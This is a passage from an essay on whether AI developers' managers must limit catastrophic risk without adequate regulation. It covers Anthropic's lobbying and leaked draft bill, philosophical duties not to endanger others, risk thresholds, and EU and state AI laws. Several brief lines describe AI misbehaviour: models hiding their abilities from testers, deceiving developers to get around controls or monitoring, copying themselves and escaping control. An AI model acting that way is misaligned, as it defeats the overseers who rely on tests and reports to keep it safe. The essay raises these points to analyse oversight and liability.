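Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape their own regulator's rules to favor themselves. Eric Miller, a Washington consultant on technology and regulation, accuses Amodei of this in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He argues that only rich companies could afford mandatory independent testing, and that Anthropic can hire people to deal with complicated rules while a ten-person start-up cannot. He compares the proposals to a system in which the makers of patented drugs design an approval process so expensive that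 no generic drug ever reaches the market.

Supporters of regulation can share this worry. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks it is foolish to say that AI needs no rules, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

One reply is that the rules would exempt small companies. Amodei wants mandatory testing only for models trained with more than a threshold amount of computing power, and a company that can afford to train such a model can probably afford to have it tested. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, doubts that the exemption would last. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his objection that a draft bill by Anthropic sets the threshold at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which would eventually cover many start-ups. He has a point, because training runs keep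 growing, but a regulator could raise the threshold as they do.

A second reply is that keeping some companies out of a market can be justified. Aircraft certification makes it harder to start an aircraft manufacturer, but few passengers would want to abolish it for that reason. Miller shows that Anthropic might profit from stricter rules, but whether the rules are excessive depends on the danger, which he barely discusses. Some of the proposals would also burden the leading companies most. A speed limit on self-improvement, for example, would hold back whichever company was ahead and might let others catch up.

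Capture can also make rules too weak. A company may publicly call for regulation and then use its access to officials to obtain a law that it can easily comply with. For catastrophic risk, this is more dangerous than capture that adds unnecessary tests, because a missing test could lead to deaths rather than just extra expense.

### How to tell institution-building from lobbying

A company's motives are hard to observe and usually mixed, so it is better to examine its conduct. A developer that sincerely wants an adequate regulator should do most of the following:

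- support rules that would cost it something, including rules that it does not already follow;
- ask for much the same things in private as in public;
- give officials the facts that hurt its case as well as those that help;
- let the regulator tighten the rules as it learns more;
- back a stronger bill even if somebody else wrote it.

A company can fail one of these tests for a good reason, as when it opposes an unworkable bill and proposes a better one.

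SB 1047 was an early test of this duty, and most of the industry failed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government. A company can sincerely prefer federal law, since one national rule is simpler and covers more companies. But that preference is convincing only if the company then works for a federal law at least as strong.

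Anthropic's record on the bill was more mixed. In July 2024 it asked legislators to remove the new state agency the bill would have created and to narrow the state's power to enforce safety rules before any harm occurred. Legislators accepted much of this, and Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Anthropic came closer to supporting the bill than its main competitors did, but it had asked California not to create a regulator, which is hard to reconcile with what Ferretti considers a company's first duty. Amodei has since written that he had "mixed feelings" about the bill because he feared that early rules would miss the real risks.

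Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025 and says it helped pass that bill and similar laws in New York and Illinois. OpenAI, by contrast, asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had already accepted certain federal or European commitments. Anthropic's support was useful, but it is fairly weak evidence that the company is willing to make sacrifices, because SB 53 largely required things it already did.

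### The leaked federal draft

A harder test came in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

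The model in the release case could cause 10,000 times that much damage. Even so, a court might decide that a 1-in-1,000 chance was not "imminent", and the Commerce Department could not then stop the release.

Hashim compares the draft unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what makes a model safe. The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, models that escape control and automated AI research.

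The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including those Anthropic had helped pass. In June, the company had told Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). The two positions are consistent only if the draft was rigorous, and it is hard to call a law rigorous if its regulator isn't allowed to set standards.

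Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft in a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that the draft left out some things the company wanted, that the damage thresholds came from California law, and that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that left the states unconstrained. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency but also to guard against abuse of the power to block a model. He promised to revise the language on state laws.

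The point about votes deserves some weight, because even an ideal bill protects nobody if it fails to pass. But legislators also learn from a company's opening draft how little they can ask for. Mowshowitz objects that the draft treats AI like an ordinary workplace hazard, although some AI disasters would be irreversible. He would let the government take a model down first and argue in court afterward. This order seems better for catastrophic risk, as long as a court hears the case soon, because a wrongly blocked model can return to the market a few weeks later.

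Amodei later conceded part of the criticism. *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技 on a post he published in December, says he admitted that Anthropic should not have presented the text as a seemingly complete bill and that the text would have overridden too much state law. He denied that the company had abandoned strict regulation and said it had sought the strongest rules that were politically achievable. He said it would now support his five principles, with federal law mainly as a minimum that states could exceed.

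This position is better than the October draft, though Anthropic adopted it after a leak and a public outcry. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, notes that the proposals have been received coolly outside the company. Anthropic may therefore soon have to choose between a weak bill that can pass and a strong one written by someone else.

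## The view that managers keep the duty not to endanger others

When a town's health inspectors go on strike, a restaurant owner still has to keep her chicken refrigerated. She had that duty before the strike, and the inspectors only checked that she met it. Some philosophers take a similar view of companies whose technology has no regulator. They think managers have always had a duty not to endanger the public, which they usually met by obeying good safety laws, and that the duty is just easier to notice when those laws are missing.

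The duty not to endanger others is a retained duty, meaning that managers have always held it and no institution ever took it over from them. It differs from the duties that, in Singer's theory, pass to companies because the state has failed.

### Why no institution can take over the duty

Institutions can take over a task when all that matters is that somebody does it. If the tax office redistributes enough income, a citizen does not have to work out how much of her salary to give to poorer strangers. But a government cannot take over factory managers' duty not to poison a river. It can forbid the poisoning, watch for it and punish it, but the managers themselves still have to refrain from it.

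The argument for profit-seeking managers does not account for this difference. One of its premises is that people may leave a protective task to others who perform it adequately. That is plausible for inspecting factories or catching offenders, but not for the duty not to commit offences.

A good regulator does relieve managers of some work. A carmaker whose brakes meet a sound legal standard does not have to work out from scratch how quickly a car should be able to stop. If there is no standard, the carmaker has to work that out itself.

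Arthur Ripstein's *The Division of Responsibility and the Law of Tort* (2004) finds a basis for this view in Rawls. Rawls wrote almost nothing about tort law, which lets people sue those who wrongfully injure them, but he did describe a "division of responsibility". Society gives citizens fair shares of liberty, opportunity and income, and citizens are then responsible for what they make of their lives. Ripstein argues that this division makes sense only if citizens also have duties to one another. If you are free to injure me while pursuing your plans, I bear the harm they cause, and I can hardly be responsible for how my own life turns out.

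On this reading, Rawls excused people pursuing their own ends from correcting the overall distribution of wealth, but not from taking care to avoid endangering others. Ripstein denies that the duty to respect other people's bodies and property derives from the state's aim of distributing opportunities fairly. He contrasts this duty with the power to make a citizen's arrest, which may be just a power the state delegates. A duty that people owe directly to each other would not lapse when the state is absent, as a delegated one might.

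Ripstein also limits what people owe. Tort law distinguishes injuring someone from failing to help, and imposes no general duty to rescue a stranger, even when the rescue would be easy. Likewise, a developer must not endanger people with its own model, but it need not stockpile vaccines in case somebody else's model helps cause an epidemic.

His account has critics. Zanitelli, in *Rawls y responsabilidad civil*, challenges the claim that Rawls exempts private law from his principles of distributive justice, and *On Rawlsian Contractualism and the Private Law* cites Samuel Freeman's argument that those principles apply to it. If the critics are right, legislators should consider the distribution of wealth when they decide who pays for accidents. But this would not imply that companies may cause accidents before legislators decide.

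Ripstein makes the enforcement of private rights depend on a largely just society. But he doubts that background injustice entitles anyone to disregard other people's safety. He points out that few would argue that great inequality frees the rich to ignore the safety of the poor.

### Duties that bind managers anywhere

Ripstein wrote about private citizens, but Nien-hê Hsieh extends the duty not to harm to managers in his 2016 presidential address to the Society for Business Ethics. He argues that it binds them as natural persons, whatever one thinks a company is for. He therefore rejects the reply that business has its own rules. Many philosophers doubt that companies themselves are moral agents, but his argument does not require them to be.

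Heath would object that markets must need a special morality because competition harms people all the time. Hsieh answers by comparing competition to courtship. If two people want to marry the same person, one of them will be disappointed, yet nobody thinks courtship suspends ordinary morality. Similarly, a company that wins customers from a competitor deprives it of a benefit it hoped for. Damaging the competitor's factory or tainting its products would be a different kind of harm, which is not allowed in markets either.

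Hsieh separates the duty not to harm people from the duty to protect them from harm by others. Protecting people often requires authority over others, which states claim but companies lack. He warns that companies could undermine the state's legitimacy by exercising such authority, although he accepts that they may have to help build better institutions. For AI, this suggests that a developer is responsible for its own models but should not police its competitors' models.

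The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, divide responsibility in much the same way. States must protect people from abuse by companies, and companies must respect human rights. A company can breach its responsibility without breaking any national law. That responsibility applies whether or not a state can or will meet its own obligations, and it does not reduce those obligations.

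The principles cover potential as well as actual harm, and companies should assess potential harm before launching a product. The severity of a harm depends on its scale, its scope and whether anyone could put it right, so an AI catastrophe would rank as most severe on all three. Small companies have the same responsibility as large ones. A company cannot offset a failure to respect rights by supporting rights elsewhere, so an AI developer could not make up for an unsafe release by campaigning for a good safety law.

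The principles state expected conduct but do not create legal liability, and they don't show why companies have the responsibility. *Business Responsibilities for Human Rights* (Hsieh, 2017) distinguishes a moral approach, which treats human rights as basic rights that people have whether or not institutions recognize them, from an institutional one, which starts from international documents that give states the main duties. Someone who takes the institutional approach might doubt that companies have human rights duties, but the duty not to expose strangers to death for profit is much older than those documents and does not depend on them.

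### Murphy's stronger claim

Ripstein and Hsieh assign different tasks to institutions and individuals. Liam Murphy goes further and holds that the same fundamental principles govern both. In *Dualism, Incentives and the Demands of Rawlsian Justice*, Farrelly (2005) calls Murphy a monist, in contrast to dualists such as Rawls.

Murphy sees the division of labor as a practical arrangement that makes justice less of a burden on each person. It doesn't change who holds the aims of justice. When institutions work badly, people should pursue those aims by the most effective means, and acting directly can achieve more than campaigning for reform. This conflicts with Ferretti's ranking, which puts helping to create a regulator before self-regulation.

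If Murphy is right, managers keep a duty to promote equality as well as a duty not to endanger people. But the case for safety does not depend on such a broad claim. A manager could agree with Scheffler that justice is mainly the responsibility of institutions and still accept that she must not put strangers' lives at risk.

Murphy's emphasis on effective means may also protect individuals less well than Ripstein's account. If managers mainly had to promote safety overall, they might endanger some people now to gain influence over a future law. That is harder to justify if managers owe a duty to each person.

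### How a retained duty differs from a transferred one

How much managers owe, and to whom, depends partly on whether they always had a duty or acquired it when the state failed. The company has to act in either case.

The duty not to endanger others, which managers retain, is narrower than a duty transferred to them from regulators, but it is harder to escape. A company that fills in for a missing regulator might have to track chip sales and prepare hospitals, and it could run out of money or staff long before it finished. But it can always avoid endangering the public with an unsafe model, if only by not releasing it.

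Cost also affects this duty differently from a duty to help. People who help strangers may usually stop when helping becomes too expensive, but a trucking firm that cannot afford working brakes has to stay off the road. Cost does help determine what counts as safe enough. Ripstein describes the standard as reasonable care, which depends on everybody's interests in both liberty and security, so it does not require trucks to drive at five miles an hour. But the standard is set for trucking in general, and one firm's thin profits don't change it. In the release case, the $1 billion cost of delay is similarly relevant to whether the safeguards are a reasonable precaution for any developer, but it doesn't exempt a developer that is close to bankruptcy.

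Other people's failures to do their part change some duties but not others. In *Moral demands in nonideal theory*, Murphy (2000) argues that beneficence, the duty to promote other people's well-being, cannot fairly demand more of those who do their part when others do not. Suppose five AI developers ought to share the cost of a $500 million testing center, and four refuse. By Murphy's reasoning, the fifth still owes only about $100 million.

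The duty not to endanger people isn't divided among companies. If four developers are reckless, a fifth still has the same duty to the people its own model endangers, just as drunk drivers on the road don't entitle a sober one to drink. Whether a competitor would cause the same disaster anyway is a separate question about what one company can achieve.

The two kinds of duty also give different people grounds for complaint. If the developer refuses to help pay for the testing center, the public as a whole may complain about this company and the other four alike. If it endangers a farmer in Kenya, she has a complaint of her own, even though she cannot vote for anyone with power over the company. Ripstein says that people owe such duties to each other "severally" (one by one). The developer therefore cannot answer the farmer's complaint by pointing out how much the model has helped someone else.

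Finally, a retained duty continues after a regulator takes over, whereas a transferred one would end. A manager who learns that a model is dangerous still has to act on that knowledge, even if the model has already passed every official test.

### Whether the duty has any content without a regulator

All this assumes that managers can tell when they are wrongly endangering the public, and perhaps they can't. Every activity imposes some risk, so a duty that forbade all risk would forbid nearly everything. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) gives the example of making toast, which has perhaps a one-in-billions chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbor but doesn't violate the neighbor's rights.

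Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) make it worse in *The paralysis argument* by considering the distant future. They argue that because many ordinary actions have large consequences that nobody can foresee, the usual prohibitions on doing harm absurdly imply that we should do as little as possible.

Forbidding only risks above some level would help, but it is hard to say where that level would come from. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson takes up Robert Nozick's point that traditional theories of rights count stealing even a pin as a violation of the owner's rights. Because these theories draw no line between large and small thefts, they have no principled way to draw one between large and small probabilities of harm, so any limit has to come from outside them. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012)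 tries to solve the problem within a theory of rights by considering the rights of people who impose risks as well as the rights of people exposed to them. Even if he succeeds, managers would still have to derive a numerical limit from his principles.

Regulators set a limit on risk by choosing a number. No moral principle makes 20 miles an hour, rather than 18 or 23, the proper speed past a school. But once the authorities post a limit, drivers know how fast they may go, and parents know what speed to expect. Without a limit, sensible people can disagree widely about how much risk is acceptable. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2 percent chance that AI development leads to human extinction, because AI might save us from other dangers. Häggström thinks current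 risks are far too high, but he declines to name the level he would accept.

This is a serious objection. Hsieh concedes that his account still needs a theory of permissible risk, and Ripstein concedes that the division of responsibility does not determine exactly how much care people owe. If managers owe only "reasonable care", and reasonable people disagree this much, a developer could sincerely believe that almost any release was permissible. The critic can conclude that managers' duty is incomplete without a regulator to specify what it requires as well as enforce it.

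### Cases that need no regulator

The objection shows that the duty's limits are unclear, but the duty still has content. Nobody needs a statute to know that it is wrong to play Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger. Smith observes that no amount of enjoyment could justify it, that a bystander may use force to stop it, and that the state may punish it even if the gun does not fire.

The probability of death doesn't fully explain why. Smith imagines putting one bullet in one of 100,000 revolvers, picking a revolver at random, spinning the cylinder and firing at the stranger. With six chambers in each gun, the chance of killing him is 1 in 600,000, but firing still seems plainly wrong. It seems no better if the shooter doesn't want to impose any risk and fires only to get a slice of toast that somebody has promised him.

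The early release resembles Russian roulette in one respect, since the developer wants the money and not the danger. But a useful model also benefits its users, whereas Russian roulette benefits nobody. A better reason to condemn the early release is that the developer has a safer way to provide the same product. We don't need to know what infection rate a hospital should tolerate to call a surgeon careless for not washing her hands. A developer seems careless on any plausible standard if it skips safeguards that would cost a fifth of its profit and cut the chance of catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The duty is therefore definite enough to require the delay, but this argument does not settle whether the remaining 1-in-10,000 chance is acceptable.

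### Caution when nobody knows the limit

A driver in thick fog may not know what speed is safe, but she knows she should slow down. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* develops a related idea for decisions in which people are unsure of both the facts and the morality. One of its principles is that it is wrong to risk more harm than anyone could realistically repair. If applied to every possible death, this principle would probably bring back paralysis, since driving can kill. It is more plausible as a reason for extra caution about catastrophic harms.

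William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years, offers a more usable rule in *Principles for the AGI Race*: impose significant risks on others only with overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Benefits 1.1 times the harms would not be enough, because the estimates could easily be wrong, but benefits ten times the harms might be. He adds that independent reviewers should check the case for imposing the risk.

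By this standard, the early release fails badly, because its expected harm is twice its profit. Even after the delay, the $4 billion profit is only four times the expected harm of $1 billion, so the release would need another $6 billion in benefits to users or others to reach a ratio of ten. Saunders's rule could require more safeguards than the market failures approach, which requires a safeguard only if it prevents more harm than it costs.

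Saunders also ranks kinds of safety evidence. Mathematical proof that a disaster is impossible would be best, but he thinks it unattainable for AI. Extensive tests that try and fail to reveal dangerous abilities rank lower, and a general feeling that the model is probably fine ranks last. He considers it unacceptable to find a dangerous behavior and patch only that behavior, because developers who don't understand the cause cannot know how many similar problems remain.

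The duty not to endanger others therefore includes finding out what the dangers are. *Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, on the Blog of the APA, uses Torsten Wilholt's distinction between what people know they don't know and what they cannot yet imagine. A company can investigate the first kind of ignorance. A developer that knows it has never tested a model's ability to copy itself cannot later claim that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

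### The Manhattan Project's check on igniting the atmosphere

Häggström compares AI developers with the physicists of the Manhattan Project, who faced a similar question without a regulator. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, it was still somewhat uncertain whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three physicists who studied the question concluded that ignition was very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead, and we now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited.

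Häggström finds similar language in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and released it although it said more research was needed to characterize such risks fully.

The comparison depends partly on how strong the physicists' evidence was. Häggström dates their report to 1946, after the test, so its last sentence is imperfect evidence of what they believed in July 1945. Saunders reads the history more favorably and thinks their calculations put the matter beyond reasonable doubt. But he says he would have opposed the test if the evidence had been much weaker, and that a 1-in-1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too high. The release case has the same chance of disaster, although the disaster is smaller than the end of all life.

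Whoever is right about 1945, the physicists had to investigate whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and they needed good evidence that it would not before going ahead. It would be absurd to say that they could have skipped the calculation because no official standard existed for that risk.

AI developers have a harder task than the physicists, who could calculate from a well-tested theory. Häggström points out that no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter, and that a capable model may hide its abilities from testers. He concludes that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. If they cannot, the duty gives them a reason to wait rather than assume the model is safe.

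### Standards borrowed from other hazards

Managers without a regulator can also look at the limits people use for other dangers. According to Hansson, the most common proposals are to treat a risk of death as a concern when it exceeds 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, and proposed limits above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. He stresses that these are the levels people accept, which may not be the levels they ought to accept.

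Hansson also explains why the absence of visible harm proves little. Studies of disease in human populations can reliably detect only fairly large effects, so they may miss a substance that kills 1 person in 100. If society accepts only 1 death in 100,000, he suggests a 1,000-fold safety margin. AI models have no dose that a developer could reduce by that factor, but a test that finds no harm may likewise fall far short of showing that a model is safe enough.

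The limits themselves are harder to transfer. Suppose the disaster in the release case would kill 10 million of the world's 8 billion people, so that each person would have a 1-in-800 chance of dying in it. If the early release has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing the disaster, it gives each person a 1-in-800,000 chance of dying, which is within the looser of the two common limits. A developer could therefore cite that limit to defend a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 10 million people.

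Smith describes a simpler case with the same flaw. Someone could dump a toxic chemical into a pond, giving one neighbor a 1-in-1,000 chance of harm, or into a river, giving each of a million people a 1-in-1,000,000 chance. A limit on the risk to each person might forbid using the pond but allow using the river, even though the chance of harming at least one person along the river is about 63 percent. A standard for frontier AI should therefore also limit the overall chance that the disaster happens.

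The risk limit should also cover more than one release. Häggström warns that if a 2 percent risk of extinction were acceptable for each new model, extinction would be more likely than survival after only 35 releases. In the release case, five developers that each released a model without safeguards every two months would expose each person to a risk of about 1 in 14,000 over two years, well above both common limits. If every model had safeguards, the risk would be about 1 in 134,000, which meets the looser limit but not the stricter one. A manager who may choose both the limit and the number of releases to count can often find a standard that permits what she already wanted to do.

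## How far law, liability and insurance now cover catastrophic AI risk

No law on frontier AI in the European Union or the United States sets a public limit on the chance of catastrophe. Such a limit would keep managers from picking whichever standard suits them. Regulators do have more power in December 2026 than they had a year earlier, and the European Commission can make a company withdraw a dangerous model. A manager can no longer truthfully say that nobody governs the risk, but it would be just as misleading to say that it is under control.

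### What the European Union can enforce

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models capable enough to do serious harm across society. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability* that the Act presumes a model is that capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, developers must test such models, partly by trying to provoke dangerous behavior, and must assess and mitigate the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.

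These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can now demand documents, examine a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the official text, the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Ignoring such a request is a ground for a fine, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

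The release case assumes that no law requires the delay, which is now doubtful for a developer that sells in Europe. A company with a legal duty to mitigate systemic risks would struggle to explain why it skipped such effective safeguards.

However, developers do not need approval before they release a model, so the Commission has to discover the danger and respond in time. Companies must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, but it can require safeguards against a systemic risk only after its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says it prefers to begin with technical talks and may use its new powers where talks are not enough. This is sensible with a cooperative company, but it may be too slow for the developer in the release case,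 which can finish a new model every two months.

The AI Office may also be too small. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate for its work. Pour Demain recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Fines alone might not change the decision in the release case. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would risk a fine of at most $600 million, less than the $1 billion it would gain by releasing early. The maximum fine exceeds that gain only if revenue is above about $33 billion. Losing the European market could cost a company far more, so the power to withdraw a model from that market is probably the stronger threat. Withdrawal works poorly against a model that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

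A developer could also release its model everywhere except Europe. The Commission would then lose most of its leverage, but Europeans would still be exposed to a pandemic or cyberattack that began elsewhere. It is also unclear how far the Act covers a model that a company uses only inside its American laboratories. Kierans and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that companies may use their most advanced systems this way for long periods to speed up their own research.

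### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on catastrophic AI risk. California's came first, in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces its text. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois law, SB 315, dates from July 2026.

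All three place their main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

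| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety framework and audits from 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
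| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Largest penalty for the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Power to block a dangerous model | None | None | None |

Each law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what it will do about that risk. But the company chooses its own thresholds. If the framework in the release case allowed a 1-in-500 chance of disaster, releasing now would comply with it. If the framework required a chance below 1 in 5,000, releasing now would break the law, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty of $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.1 percent of the extra profit.

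Developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessment for each new model, but they may do so on the day of the release, which gives officials no time to respond. A critical safety incident usually means that somebody has already been hurt, though the laws also count cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. These cases could be reported before anyone dies.

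Illinois is the first state to require yearly outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to unredacted documents and may not have a financial interest in the developer or accept a fee that depends on the result. This partly answers Stone's complaint that companies may choose anyone to evaluate their laboratory data, although the developer still picks the auditor and pays for the audit. The auditor's main task is to check whether the company has complied with the law, so even a careful auditor could approve a company for faithfully following a reckless framework. A developer that finishes a model every two months would release six of them between audits.

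The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, and Illinois has a similar rule. The statement covers matters such as the company's addresses, owners and contacts, and unlike a safety license, it does not depend on whether the model is safe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. New York's new office can write regulations to carry out the law and may consider further reporting requirements, so it could get better information over time, but the law does not let it stop a release.

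California and Illinois may have done more for public knowledge by protecting employees. Both states bar developers from punishing staff who work on critical safety risks if they tell the Attorney General that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. An engineer who knew the figures in the release case could report them, and officials might learn of the danger in time to speak to the company.

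### Whether the states have chosen to allow the risk

Legislators in three states have now considered catastrophic AI risk and declined to limit it. A manager who thinks she need only obey the law could read their silence as deliberate and treat it as permission. Some evidence supports her. A California Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 notes that amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, so tougher enforcement had at least been proposed. In Illinois, SB 315 passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Legislators who agreed so widely could presumably have required more.

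But California's statute says that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", in proportion to the foreseeable risks. New York's says nearly the same. Both legislatures therefore counted on managers to do more than file the required documents. All three laws also leave companies' duties under other laws in place.

This matters for the division of moral labor because a manager cannot leave a task to an institution that has expressly left part of it to her. Legislators also did not approve the particular danger in the release case, since they never saw the developer's figures. They decided to collect information before imposing limits, which resembles what Amodei says Anthropic first asked for, so they have not yet judged how much risk to accept.

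### Federal bills and the Paris Call

Congress could give American officials the powers that the states have withheld. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main proposals, none of which was law in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in force. They differ in what a company would have to do before anyone intervened:

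- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies, let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

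The MONITOR Act would change the release case most directly, because the managers could not release the model until an official agreed. The SAFE AI Act might eventually do more, but most of its measures would not start until 18 months after Congress passed it. In that time, the developer could finish nine more models. If each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the combined chance would be about 0.9 percent.

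Since an AI disaster could start anywhere, national laws would protect people better if governments agreed on common rules. The most recent attempt is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signers promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so a company could keep to the Paris Call and still release the model now. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

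### How the laws measure up

The table roughly scores catastrophic risk from frontier AI on the five conditions that must hold before managers may leave institutions to handle a danger.

| | European Union | American states |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the harm | Yes | Mostly |
| Understands the harm | Partly | Very little |
| Can act in time | Possibly | No |
| Can enforce its rules | Partly | Weakly |
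| Is safe from being undermined | Unclear | Doubtful |

Coverage has improved most. A few years ago, no statute in these places mentioned catastrophic risk from AI, and now four do in some form. The remaining gaps are mainly at the limits of the laws' scope, such as companies too small for the states' main duties and people who live outside the places that passed the laws.

How well regulators understand AI models depends on what information they can get. The Commission can examine a model directly and has held technical talks with developers for over a year, while state officials mostly read summaries that the companies write. New York and Illinois charge large developers the cost of running their programs, which should at least pay for some staff, but neither program has begun.

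The state laws fail on timing because they never give an official the chance to block a product. They do carry penalties, but these are too small to influence a decision worth $1 billion. The EU can block a product, but it is too early to know how readily it will. Its enforcement powers were four months old at the beginning of December, and a regulator that prefers talks may be slow to order the withdrawal of a popular product.

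Anthropic's leaked draft bill and OpenAI's request to Governor Newsom could both have weakened the states' rules, though Anthropic has since changed its position. The EU's office relies on companies for information and cooperation, so it may become reluctant to offend them.

So institutions protect the public from catastrophic AI risk better than they did, but still not adequately, because adequate protection requires all five conditions to hold at once. A defender of profit-seeking could reply that regulators are only part of the system and that courts make companies pay for the harm they do.

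### Negligence law and the tugboat without a radio

Negligence law requires people to take reasonable care and to compensate those they injure by failing to do so. The state AI laws leave negligence law in place but don't let victims sue over violations of their own provisions.

Companies often defend themselves by showing that they did what everyone else in the industry does. Kierans and colleagues describe a famous American case of 1932, in which the court held that a tugboat should have carried a working radio receiver even though most tugboats did not. A radio was cheap compared with the cargo that was lost for want of one. Learned Hand, the judge in that case, later turned the idea into a formula. A precaution is reasonable if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

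B < P × L

In the release case, B is the $1 billion cost of delay, and P × L is the $9 billion of expected harm that delay prevents. Skipping the safeguards is plainly negligent under Hand's formula, whatever other developers do. The managers' legal duty of care therefore requires the same thing as their moral duty, even in a country with no AI statute.

Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have some legal force for this reason. The AI Risk Management Framework from the United States' National Institute of Standards and Technology is voluntary, but a court could consult it when deciding what a reasonable developer would have done, and a company that ignored it might have to explain why. The safety frameworks that state laws require could serve as evidence in the same way, which would help a plaintiff suing a developer that promised a test and skipped it.

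This makes self-regulation more serious than it looks, but only where a standard is specific. The federal framework does not specify an acceptable chance of catastrophe, so it would not settle whether a 1 in 1,000 chance is reasonable. Victims would also have to prove that the model caused their injuries, which may be difficult if, for example, terrorists used several textbooks as well as the model's advice.

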